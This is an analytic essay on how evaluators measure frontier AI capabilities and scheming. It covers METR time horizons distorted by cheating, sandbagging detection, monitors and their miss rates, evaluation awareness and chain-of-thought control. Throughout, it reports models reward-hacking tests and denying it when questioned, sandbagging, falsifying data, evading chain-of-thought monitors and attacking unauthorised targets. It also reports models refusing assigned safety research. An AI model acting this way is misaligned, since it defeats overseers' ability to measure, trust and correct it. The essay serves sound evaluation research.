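For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to search 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers decided that 14 were real cases. Those 14 runs were about 4% of the total, but rescoring them as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The upper end of the confidence interval fell from 10 hours to 6.

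A few runs can have such a large effect because a strong model's horizon depends largely on its few successes on long tasks. Cheating also seems to be common on these tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of METR's report of that name, states that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

If two people each spent half an hour on every transcript, reviewing the 27 runs flagged by the monitor would take 27 person-hours, compared with 385 for all 385 runs. The monitor saves less time when a model cheats more often, because there are more runs to review.

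The monitor had caught 95% of a set of cheating examples from other models. At that rate, it would have missed less than one cheating run among the 385. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because someone had already discovered all of those examples. A newer model may cheat in ways that neither the monitor nor the reviewers recognise, and its score would be too high by an unknown amount.

Evaluators cannot rely on asking a model afterwards whether it cheated. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned, models often failed to admit it, and they described their behavior as wrong less than half the time.

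### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. The model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
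| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The choice of rule changes the answer more than twentyfold, and each answer also depends on how much of the cheating METR detected. The highest figure is far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain why the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work.

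Each rule makes a different assumption about what would have happened if the model hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed, but a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Discarding the runs assumes it would have done about as well as on other tasks of similar length, which is doubtful if the model mostly cheats on the tasks it finds hardest. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get the points by any means, and that depends heavily on the test's weaknesses.

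Fixing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks would give a better answer, but that takes time, and the model may find new loopholes. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that its prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. This also makes comparisons harder, because a change in wording between two releases could change how often the models cheat and therefore their scores.

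METR therefore relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge the risk. It concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

METR also found it reassuring that the model cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably detect more serious problems too. If a later model were caught cheating much less often, its time horizon would be easier to measure, but the drop would be less reassuring if the model had learned to evade monitoring.

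### How the rule changes the comparison

METR's May 2026 list of time horizons has no figure for GPT-5.5, the release before GPT-5.6 Sol, so the nearest available comparison is with GPT-5.4. Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports METR's preliminary estimates for that model as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when cheating counts as success.

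| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparent increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 2 times |
| Discard them | Not reported | 71 hours | Perhaps 5 to 12 times |
| Count them as successes | 13 hours | Over 270 hours | Over 20 times |

The middle row assumes that GPT-5.4's missing figure lies between its other two, as Sol's does. On METR's long-run trend, a twofold increase takes about seven months and a twentyfold increase about two and a half years. Someone could therefore use the same runs to argue for either steady improvement or a very large jump.

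Scoring the two models under different rules makes the comparison even worse. Comparing 13 hours for the older model with 11.3 for the newer one would make the newer model look slightly less capable, while comparing 5.7 hours with 270 would suggest a 47-fold improvement. Evaluators could do this without intending to mislead, for example if they had time to find the cheating in one model's runs but not the other's.

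The choice of scoring rule also changes how Sol compares with its competitors. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the standard rule's estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success makes the estimate 24 times as high.

Counting cheating as failure seems the best default for comparing releases, because METR normally uses this rule and it doesn't reward a model for finding flaws in the test. But it can hide progress if newer models cheat more often on tasks they could do honestly. Publishing a second score, with cheating counted as success, shows readers how much the rule affects the result. When the two scores are as far apart as they were for Sol, it is sensible to conclude that the test did not measure the change between releases.

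The runs that METR rescored as failures are still evidence about the model. Scheming could require finding hidden files and getting around the rules of a test, so a model might fail a software task in a way that should increase concern about its ability to scheme.

### How METR checked GPT-5 for sandbagging

With sandbagging, the model itself causes the false failures. METR looked for this in its three-week evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, which OpenAI summarises in the model's system card. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. (Kwa and colleagues give o3 about 110 minutes, which would reduce the apparent improvement from 50% to 23%.)

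METR first considered whether ordinary faults had made GPT-5's score too low. It sorted failures into real and spurious ones and found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and that METR was confident showed a real limit of the model. This mattered because GPT-5 was nearing the top of the test's range. If all the remaining failures had come from broken tasks, the score would have been a poor measure of the model's capability.

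METR then used a monitor built on o4-mini, an OpenAI model released before GPT-5, to look for signs of sandbagging in 789 runs, and found no clear evidence of it. People also read some of the reasoning and saw that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It named the exact METR task in one run, but misidentified the test or the organisation running it in others.

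A clean result from such a monitor is reassuring only if the monitor usually recognises sandbagging. METR later found that a monitor built on GPT-5 caught 79% of artificial examples. The misses may not be random, because a model that can hide its intention from the monitor once can probably do it every time. The chance of missing all of ten sandbagged runs could therefore be much higher than the roughly one in six million that random misses would imply.

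Earlier METR research gives some reason for optimism about detecting deliberate underperformance. METR tested whether a monitor could tell when a model was using clues to answer questions it could not otherwise answer. When the model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the writing almost always revealed this. An elaborate plan to underperform across many tasks might be visible for the same reason. But deciding to give one wrong answer takes much less reasoning and may leave no trace in the writing.

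METR also asked OpenAI for assurances about things METR couldn't observe. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. It also said that the measured capabilities were consistent with the computing power used in training, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results and no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance.

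These assurances helped METR judge whether the developer knew of a large elicitation gap that METR had missed. OpenAI's statement about elicitation techniques put only a loose upper bound on that gap because of the word "drastically". A technique that doubled the time horizon might not count as drastic, yet its effect would be larger than the measured improvement from o3 to GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said it had shared any such techniques with METR, which is more useful because METR could try them. METR had not independently verified the assurances for that model and assumed they were true.

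Readers of METR's GPT-5 report can check less than METR could. Sato, a METR author, wrote in a forum reply that the published version left out further details and specific wording from the assurance checklist, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities or sabotage AI development. It expected the same of a model that improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3. It acknowledged that it had not taken rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests. Doing so undetected would have required an unlikely leap in ability, and OpenAI's background information gave METR no reason to expect one.

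This was a reasonable judgement for GPT-5, but part of it would be weaker for a more capable model. METR was reassured that the time horizon fitted the existing trend, but a model that wanted to hide its progress convincingly would aim for a score that fitted the trend.

These checks also took time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI its list of questions on 5 November and received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November. METR examined the reasoning in only 81 transcripts, 31 of them from the kind of tasks that determine the time horizon. The monitor flagged seven runs for possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms.

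### Why the gap can grow with capability

A more capable model may sometimes need less help from testers, which makes the ordinary elicitation gap smaller. The gap caused by sandbagging can instead grow with capability, because a more capable model has more ability to hide and may be better at hiding it.

Suppose a model wants to appear no more capable than some level L. If its real capability C is above L and it manages to hide a share q of the difference, its score is

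M = C − q · (C − L)

The elicitation gap is q · (C − L), so it grows with C even if q stays the same. If q is 1, the score stays at L however much the model improves.

On a hypothetical scale from 0 to 100, let L be 40. An older model with a capability of 50 hides 20% of the difference between its capability and L, so it scores 48. A newer model with a capability of 70 hides 80% of the difference and scores 46. The newer model scores 2 points lower even though its capability is 20 points higher.

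Evidence that models can do this well is still limited. Forkast describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game a sandbagging assessment. In about 70% of the samples where it tried, the model was completely wrong about what the test measured, so its strategy didn't work. This suggests a low q for that model in that test. But models could get better at recognising a test's purpose with each release, so a low q for one model may be a poor guide to the next.

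Sandbagging is a particularly awkward problem for tests of scheming-relevant capabilities. Unlike a test of arithmetic, a test of deception or situational awareness measures largely the same abilities that a model would use to sandbag. The models with the strongest scheming-relevant capabilities would therefore also be the best able to hide them.

### Fine-tuning as a countermeasure

Fine-tuning can reveal hidden ability without relying on the model to cooperate. A few examples can't normally teach a difficult new skill, so if performance rises sharply after fine-tuning on them, the model probably had most of the ability already.

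*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) first tested this on language models deliberately trained to behave like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password, and it sometimes restored abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts, often restored the ability, but the researchers warned that fine-tuning might be unreliable in such cases.

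Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test more realistic in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't reliably tell them from the normal ones. Training consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, even with a single correct demonstration. But it sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

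This makes fine-tuning more useful for measuring capability than for catching a dishonest model. An evaluator comparing two releases doesn't need to know why the newer one scored higher after training, provided that both receive the same training. Fine-tuning only the newer model would bring its score closer to its true capability but leave the older model's score too low, which could create a false jump between releases.

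Both experiments used models that people had trained to underperform, and a model that developed this behaviour by itself might respond differently. Good demonstrations are also hard to obtain for the tasks that matter most. A person can write out the solution to a short problem, but demonstrating a week-long research project takes a week, and nobody can demonstrate a task beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

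Fine-tuning is also hard to fit into a short access window. The evaluator needs permission to train the model, suitable examples and enough time to repeat the main runs afterwards. METR wrote in its GPT-5 evaluation that stronger elicitation through fine-tuning might become necessary as models approached dangerous levels of capability. Ten months later, the access METR listed for GPT-5.6 Sol did not include fine-tuning.

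## What unequal testing does to measures of scheming ability

On most of the tests discussed so far, more effort by the evaluator tends to raise the score. The effect is less predictable on tests of scheming-relevant abilities, partly because evaluators use three quite different kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What the testers do | What more effort does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability test with a pass mark | Tell the model to be stealthy or get round a restriction, then count the challenges it passes | Raises the count, often in jumps |
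| Instructed sabotage test | Order the model to damage some work, often while a monitor watches | Raises the damage, but can make the model easier or harder to catch |
| Propensity test | Give the model a chance to misbehave and record how often it does | Moves the rate in either direction |

### Under-elicitation near a pass mark

Google DeepMind's 2025 battery of five stealth and eleven situational awareness challenges has a pass mark based on the stealth a model would need to cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues put this at the 95th percentile of human ability by comparing models with employees. Code review and security monitoring have stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight should need similar skill.

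In the situational awareness challenges, the model runs as an agent on a simulated computer, where its own settings hinder it. In one, it needs a database, but its configuration file disables the database tool. The model isn't told this, so it has to discover the problem and edit the file. To pass a situational awareness challenge, a model has to succeed in more than 20% of attempts. To pass a stealth challenge, it has to outperform the top half of the people who tried it.

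The best of the seven models passed two stealth challenges and three situational awareness challenges, well below the four and nine at which the argument would have failed. Lowering the 20% mark to 10% would have raised the situational awareness count only to four, and raising the mark to 40% would have lowered the count only to two.

Some individual results were much closer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet re-enabled the database tool in 18% of its 50 attempts and would have passed with one or two more successes. Phuong and colleagues tuned their prompts only for Gemini models, reused them for the rest, and say they are less confident in the non-Gemini results. Missing results also have the same effect on the count as failures. OpenAI's o1 has no score on one stealth challenge because it refused to take part, and Phuong and colleagues ran another only on Gemini models.

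These problems matter much more for a model near the pass mark. Suppose that, with good elicitation, a newer model would succeed in 25% of attempts at each of nine situational awareness challenges and pass four stealth challenges. The inability argument should fail. But if a poorly suited harness lowers the nine success rates to 18%, the situational awareness count drops from nine to zero, and the argument appears to hold comfortably. Running 5,000 attempts instead of 50 wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 18% more precisely.

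The argument needs a low result on only one of the two abilities, so underestimating either is enough to produce false reassurance.

Giving a model more help doesn't always improve elicitation. Agents did far better when testers told them about the relevant settings, but the challenges were mainly meant to measure whether agents noticed those settings on their own. Evaluators have to judge which hints a model would find in actual use, and they could reasonably disagree.

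Phuong and colleagues tested only 2025-era models, expected situational awareness to improve soon, and took no measures against sandbagging. Their counts of two and three are therefore a poor guide to models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Instructed sabotage

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex came close to the maximum score on Apollo Research's sabotage tests. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex is also good at coding* reports that it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2 Codex. The model also beat expert machine learning practitioners. The apparent gain is 0.13 over the general-purpose predecessor or 0.22 over the coding one, and a successor could gain at most another 0.12.

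These scores are averages of the best result in ten attempts, whereas a real saboteur may get only one attempt. If the tasks were pass-or-fail and equally hard, a best-of-ten score of 0.88 would correspond to a success rate of about 19% per attempt, and 0.75 to about 13%. The real tasks probably vary in difficulty, so these percentages only illustrate how much the number of attempts matters.

Going unnoticed is a separate ability, and more computing effort can lower a model's score for it. OpenAI gave models ordinary coding tasks along with a secret instruction to escape a restricted environment and disable a monitoring process. When GPT-6 Astra reasoned more, it was more likely to mention the secret task and less likely to evade a monitor that read only its chain of thought. An evaluator with a large token budget could therefore find less stealth than one with a small budget.

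The result also depends on the monitor. In a related test, Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading the monitor that saw only the reasoning, particularly when Astra had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage. Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor that also saw its actions. If an evaluator upgrades the monitor between releases, a stealthier model may look no stealthier than the last one.

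### Propensity rates move both ways

Small changes in the wording of instructions can greatly change how often a model misbehaves, and the effect varies between models. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which a model could send false measurements to an auditor to stop regulators from closing its organisation. GPT-5 did so in 3.4% of runs when its instructions gave it a goal, and in 21% when they also said that nothing else mattered. The older o3 went from 0% to 1%. The gap between the two models therefore grew from about 3 percentage points to 20 with the change in wording.

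Across 24 test environments, the ranking was reversed, with GPT-5 acting covertly in 2.46% of runs and o3 in 5.12%. GPT-5's average depended on a scoring decision, because a stricter definition of deception cut its rate in one environment from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 environments count equally, that change alone lowered its average by about 2.3 points, nearly as much as the 2.46% that remained.

The wording of a model's goal can also determine whether extra training seems to have reduced scheming. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the released model. Their scheming rates did not differ significantly when the goal was strongly worded. When the goal was worded less strongly or there was no goal, the released model schemed about half as often as the early checkpoint.

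Clearer rules usually lower the rate at which models attack outside targets. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited using it more explicitly.

Instructions given to the models during testing can also shrink the difference between releases. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4% when neither had a policy on when to ask the user first. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so the difference fell from 15.4 percentage points to 5. The results with the policy are closer to what users experience, since it is included by default.

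A test with few runs can also easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsification.

### Apollo's assessments across releases

Apollo Research has tested more releases for scheming than most outside evaluators have, but its results do not form a single series. The table draws on Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, its reports on individual models and the developers' system cards.

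| Release | What Apollo tested | Version and access | Basis for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | In-context scheming, with strong and weak goals | Early checkpoint, then the released model | Same tasks for both versions |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 26 evaluations of capability and propensity | Reasoning version, with visible reasoning | o3 in the same environments |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Deception, in-context scheming and sabotage | Near-final checkpoint | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex on sabotage |
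| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Preliminary alignment tests | Early checkpoint and a second one | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Deception, in-context scheming, sabotage, covert action and sandbagging | Near-final checkpoint | Described as comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and sabotage in six environments | Near-final checkpoint for three days, with visible reasoning for two | GPT-5.6 Sol for behaviour, GPT-5.5 for evaluation awareness |

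The 2025 tests of in-context scheming, in which a model finds a reason to scheme within the task itself, came from a suite that Apollo Research published in December 2024. More capable models schemed more on average, but results varied greatly between tasks. Apollo originally meant the version with a strongly worded goal to measure capability, because it expected a forceful goal to override a model's own inclinations. It no longer thinks a model that schemes in 70% of runs is necessarily more capable of scheming than one that schemes in 30%, because the second may be less inclined to scheme.

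Apollo also had to change the tests as models improved. Newer models checked the sizes of files that supposedly contained another model and found them too small. Some found implausible dates. Apollo fixed these flaws, which made the scenarios more believable, but later models therefore faced different tests. Apollo reran o1 for the comparison and got different results from those it had published before.

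Neighbouring OpenAI releases are easier to compare, since Apollo usually tested the new model against recent ones, but these comparisons can miss gradual change. Apollo found GPT-5.4's rates of covert deception comparable to its predecessors', and found no evidence of substantially higher scheming risk in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol than in the models it compared them with. If each of those three releases had been 20% worse than the last, and 20% was too little to notice, the total increase would have been 73%.

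GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotage than earlier models, but its rate of covert deception stayed low. Low rates of covert deception for GPT-5.4 therefore do not show that its sabotage ability stayed the same.

The largest measured change in behaviour came with Astra. It falsified data in 0.17% of runs on a research task where Sol had done so in 36 of 100. That difference is far too large to be chance, and wording alone can't explain it if both models had the same prompt. It is less clear whether Astra would also behave better outside a test.

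### Models that recognise the test

Apollo did not formally assess Opus 4.6 because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A low rate of misbehaviour could have come from good alignment or from the model suspecting that it was being tested.

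Apollo did publish results for Astra, with a similar warning. It saw evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

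The comparison leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol because Apollo had no access to that model's chain of thought. Raising the reasoning setting by one level increased Astra's rate of written awareness by 9.5 points, compared with a 13.4-point difference between the two models. Transformer notes that Astra writes out less of its thinking than its predecessors, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than the written rate.

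Awareness of being tested doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. Apollo Research first reported that GPT-5 deceived less often in runs where it recognised an alignment test, which suggested that it behaved better when it thought someone was watching. Apollo later withdrew this interpretation. The correlation came from differences between environments, including the one where awareness was rare and the original definition had counted 57% of runs as deceptive. Within most environments, awareness and deception had no clear relationship.

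OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. This is decent evidence that the improvement was not caused by awareness of being tested that the models expressed in writing, but it can't rule out awareness they did not put in writing.

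A very low rate may also reflect training against particular kinds of misbehaviour. In another OpenAI test, models working on extremely hard hacking problems could cheat by attacking part of the test system. Sol made a substantial attempt to do so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to target this test, although it penalised cheating more generally. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Transformer, thinks such sudden drops suggest that OpenAI is fixing specific problems without changing the underlying drives, though the test results also fit OpenAI's account.

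### The UK study of research sabotage

Access to models' reasoning differed even within a single study. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5.

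The researchers built their harness on Petri, an open-source testing tool, and made it imitate Anthropic's Claude Code. Another model, Sonnet 4.5, played the user and made up the results of tool calls. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm.

This is weaker evidence for GPT-5 than for the Claude models. GPT-5 worked in an imitation of another company's product, and the researchers chose the safety topics partly from earlier conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Without GPT-5's reasoning, they would also have found it harder to tell subtle sabotage from an honest mistake.

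Lack of access to a model's reasoning most clearly affects measures of evaluation awareness. The UK study recorded none for GPT-5, whereas Apollo, which could read GPT-5's reasoning, found that the model recognised an alignment test in 14% of runs. The two used different scenarios, but a reader who compared only the UK figures might wrongly conclude that GPT-5 was much less aware of being tested than the Claude models.

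How often a model mentions that it might be in a test is an imperfect measure of how well it can recognise one, even when evaluators can read everything. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. But when the researchers asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4.5, and slightly better in some settings.

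Refusals also complicate the sabotage result. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often declined to help with the safety research, and a model that openly refuses a task has less opportunity to sabotage it in secret. When the researchers removed an instruction telling the simulated user to look for misalignment, refusals on general research tasks fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for Opus 4.5.

### Control over the chain of thought

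Overseers who rely on a model's chain of thought need to know whether the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI measures this with more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of cases in which the model follows the instruction.

The length of a model's reasoning can distort this measure, because models follow such an instruction more easily for 100 words than for 1,000. Suppose two models both succeed 80% of the time when their reasoning is short and 20% when it is long. If the older model's reasoning is short in 30% of cases and the newer one's in 90%, their overall scores will be 38% and 74%. The 36-point gap would look like a gain in control, but it comes entirely from the newer model's reasoning being short more often.

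OpenAI therefore compares reasoning of similar length. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Shorter reasoning cannot explain much of a difference that large. In UK AISI's separate test, Sol scored 48% and Astra 93%. Both scores were much higher than in OpenAI's test, but the difference between the two models was about 45 points in each.

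Matching by length is imperfect because Astra usually writes less than Sol at the same reasoning setting, so its longer reasoning may come from harder problems or higher settings. Matched scores also don't reflect that overseers have less to read from a briefer model. They are better for measuring a change in control, while unmatched scores are better for estimating what overseers will see in normal use.

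The choice of checkpoint also affects these measures. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models, so an evaluator with an early checkpoint could have missed much of the increase.

### Reasoning without writing it down

UK AISI measures how well a model can reason without writing anything down by giving it mathematics competition problems that it must answer immediately. The resulting 50% time horizon, a measure like METR's, was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than eight times as long.

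The measure is valid only if the model works out its answer internally. If a test lets it write a few lines first or calculate with a tool, the horizon will partly reflect that work. Two releases are comparable only if the test prevents this for both. More time for prompt-tuning or a better harness should matter less than on long agent tasks, since the model gives only one short answer.

UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its measured horizon. Limited testing time also reduced the depth of UK AISI's analysis and prevented it from finishing its tests of how well monitors could oversee Astra as an agent. The evidence for a large increase is still strong, because OpenAI independently found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning.

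Half an hour of competition mathematics differs from half an hour of planning sabotage. OpenAI gave Astra harder mathematics problems to solve secretly while it worked on software, choosing problems that normally required written reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected this. This suggests that Astra still can't hide long reasoning, although models may be able to hide more as they solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

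### How far evidence from general tasks carries over

Developers sometimes use general agent benchmarks to judge whether a model could carry out a scheme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Codex* acknowledges that the company had no robust test of long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help, and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, published a month later, cites TerminalBench results and the limited coherence of similar models in internal use as reasons to think that GPT-5.4 lacked the autonomy to steal its own weights or sabotage research.

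Any elicitation gap on the general benchmark then weakens the argument about scheming. McFadyen and colleagues later found that GPT-5.4 was still improving on TerminalBench when it reached their limit of 10 million tokens. CAISSI had also seen GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on hard hacking tasks after more than 50 million tokens and tens of hours. These findings don't show that the models could have carried out a long sabotage campaign, but they suggest that short benchmark runs were a poor way to rule it out.

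The effects of harnesses and token budgets probably carry over best to instructed sabotage, which also requires tools, memory and many steps. They carry over less well to control of the chain of thought, where longer reasoning lowers the score, and to propensity, where a better harness might give the model more opportunities to misbehave or make the test more obvious to it.

Direct evidence on how harnesses affect safety test results is limited. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across 60,112 scored responses, ReAct and a harness with several cooperating agents each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points compared with asking the model directly.

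A third harness lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because the harness changed the question. It split each problem between several copies of the model and usually left out the multiple-choice answers. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras used a harness that gave every copy the whole question. With multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the harness. With open-ended questions, the totals were 837 and 843. The answer format therefore made a difference of about 6 points, and the harness made almost no difference.

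The format effect includes a difference in scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the harness that split up problems lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so switching to that harness would raise Llama 4's score by 35.6 points relative to Claude Opus 4.6's.

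Gringras did not test scheming, and most of these benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer in one reply. A harness can't help much when the task needs no tools or memory. The small average effects are good evidence that wrapping a model in ReAct doesn't by itself make its answers much less safe, but we can't infer much from them about whether a better harness would help a model carry out and conceal sabotage over several hours.

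## How to separate model progress from testing effort

An evaluator who changes the harness between two releases can separate its effect from the model's by running both models with both harnesses. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Here is a hypothetical example, with scores from 0 to 100:

| | Old harness | New harness | Effect of the new harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 40 | 50 | +10 |
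| Newer model | 45 | 60 | +15 |
| Effect of the newer model | +5 | +10 | |

If the evaluator had tested each model only with the harness in use at the time, the published scores would be 40 and 60, a gain of 20 points. The model accounts for 5 of those points if both models are tested with the old harness, and 10 if both are tested with the new one.

### Why no single split is correct

The model's effect differs between harnesses because the new harness helps the newer model more. The size of this interaction is

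I = (60 − 45) − (50 − 40) = 5

The headline gain therefore consists of 5 points from changing only the model, 10 from changing only the harness, and 5 that appear only when both change. How to divide those last 5 points between the model and the harness is a matter of convention. Splitting them equally gives the model 7.5 points and the harness 12.5, which add up to the headline gain, but changing the model would not produce a 7.5-point gain with either harness.

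The size of the gain depends on which harness is used. If the new harness is the reference elicitation, the real gain is 10 points, by M = C − G, and the other 10 come from the gap in the older model's original score. Someone who still uses the old harness gains only 5 points. For scheming-relevant abilities, 10 is usually the better figure because the new harness is probably closer to actual use.

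Whether there is an interaction at all can depend on the scale. If the newer model had scored 48 and 60, the new harness would have added 10 points to the older model and 12 to the newer one, but 25% to both. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units. Comparing time horizons as ratios doesn't fully solve this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Evaluators should at least check whether their conclusion holds in both points and ratios.

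Measuring an interaction also takes many runs, because it combines the random error of four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the interaction has a standard error of 6, and an interaction of 5 points would be indistinguishable from noise. Reducing that standard error to 2.5 points would take about 1,600 independent runs for each score, or 6,400 in total. The model's average effect across the two harnesses is easier to estimate, with a standard error of 3 points without any extra runs.

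### A real crossed comparison

METR collected data of this kind when it replaced Vivaria, the evaluation software it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons for five models on the same tasks with both:

| Model | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
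| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times o3's on Vivaria and 2.1 times on Inspect. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after Sonnet 4.5, had a horizon 2.4 times Sonnet 4.5's on Vivaria and 1.6 times on Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect therefore made the difference between o3 and Sonnet 4.5 look larger and the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 look smaller.

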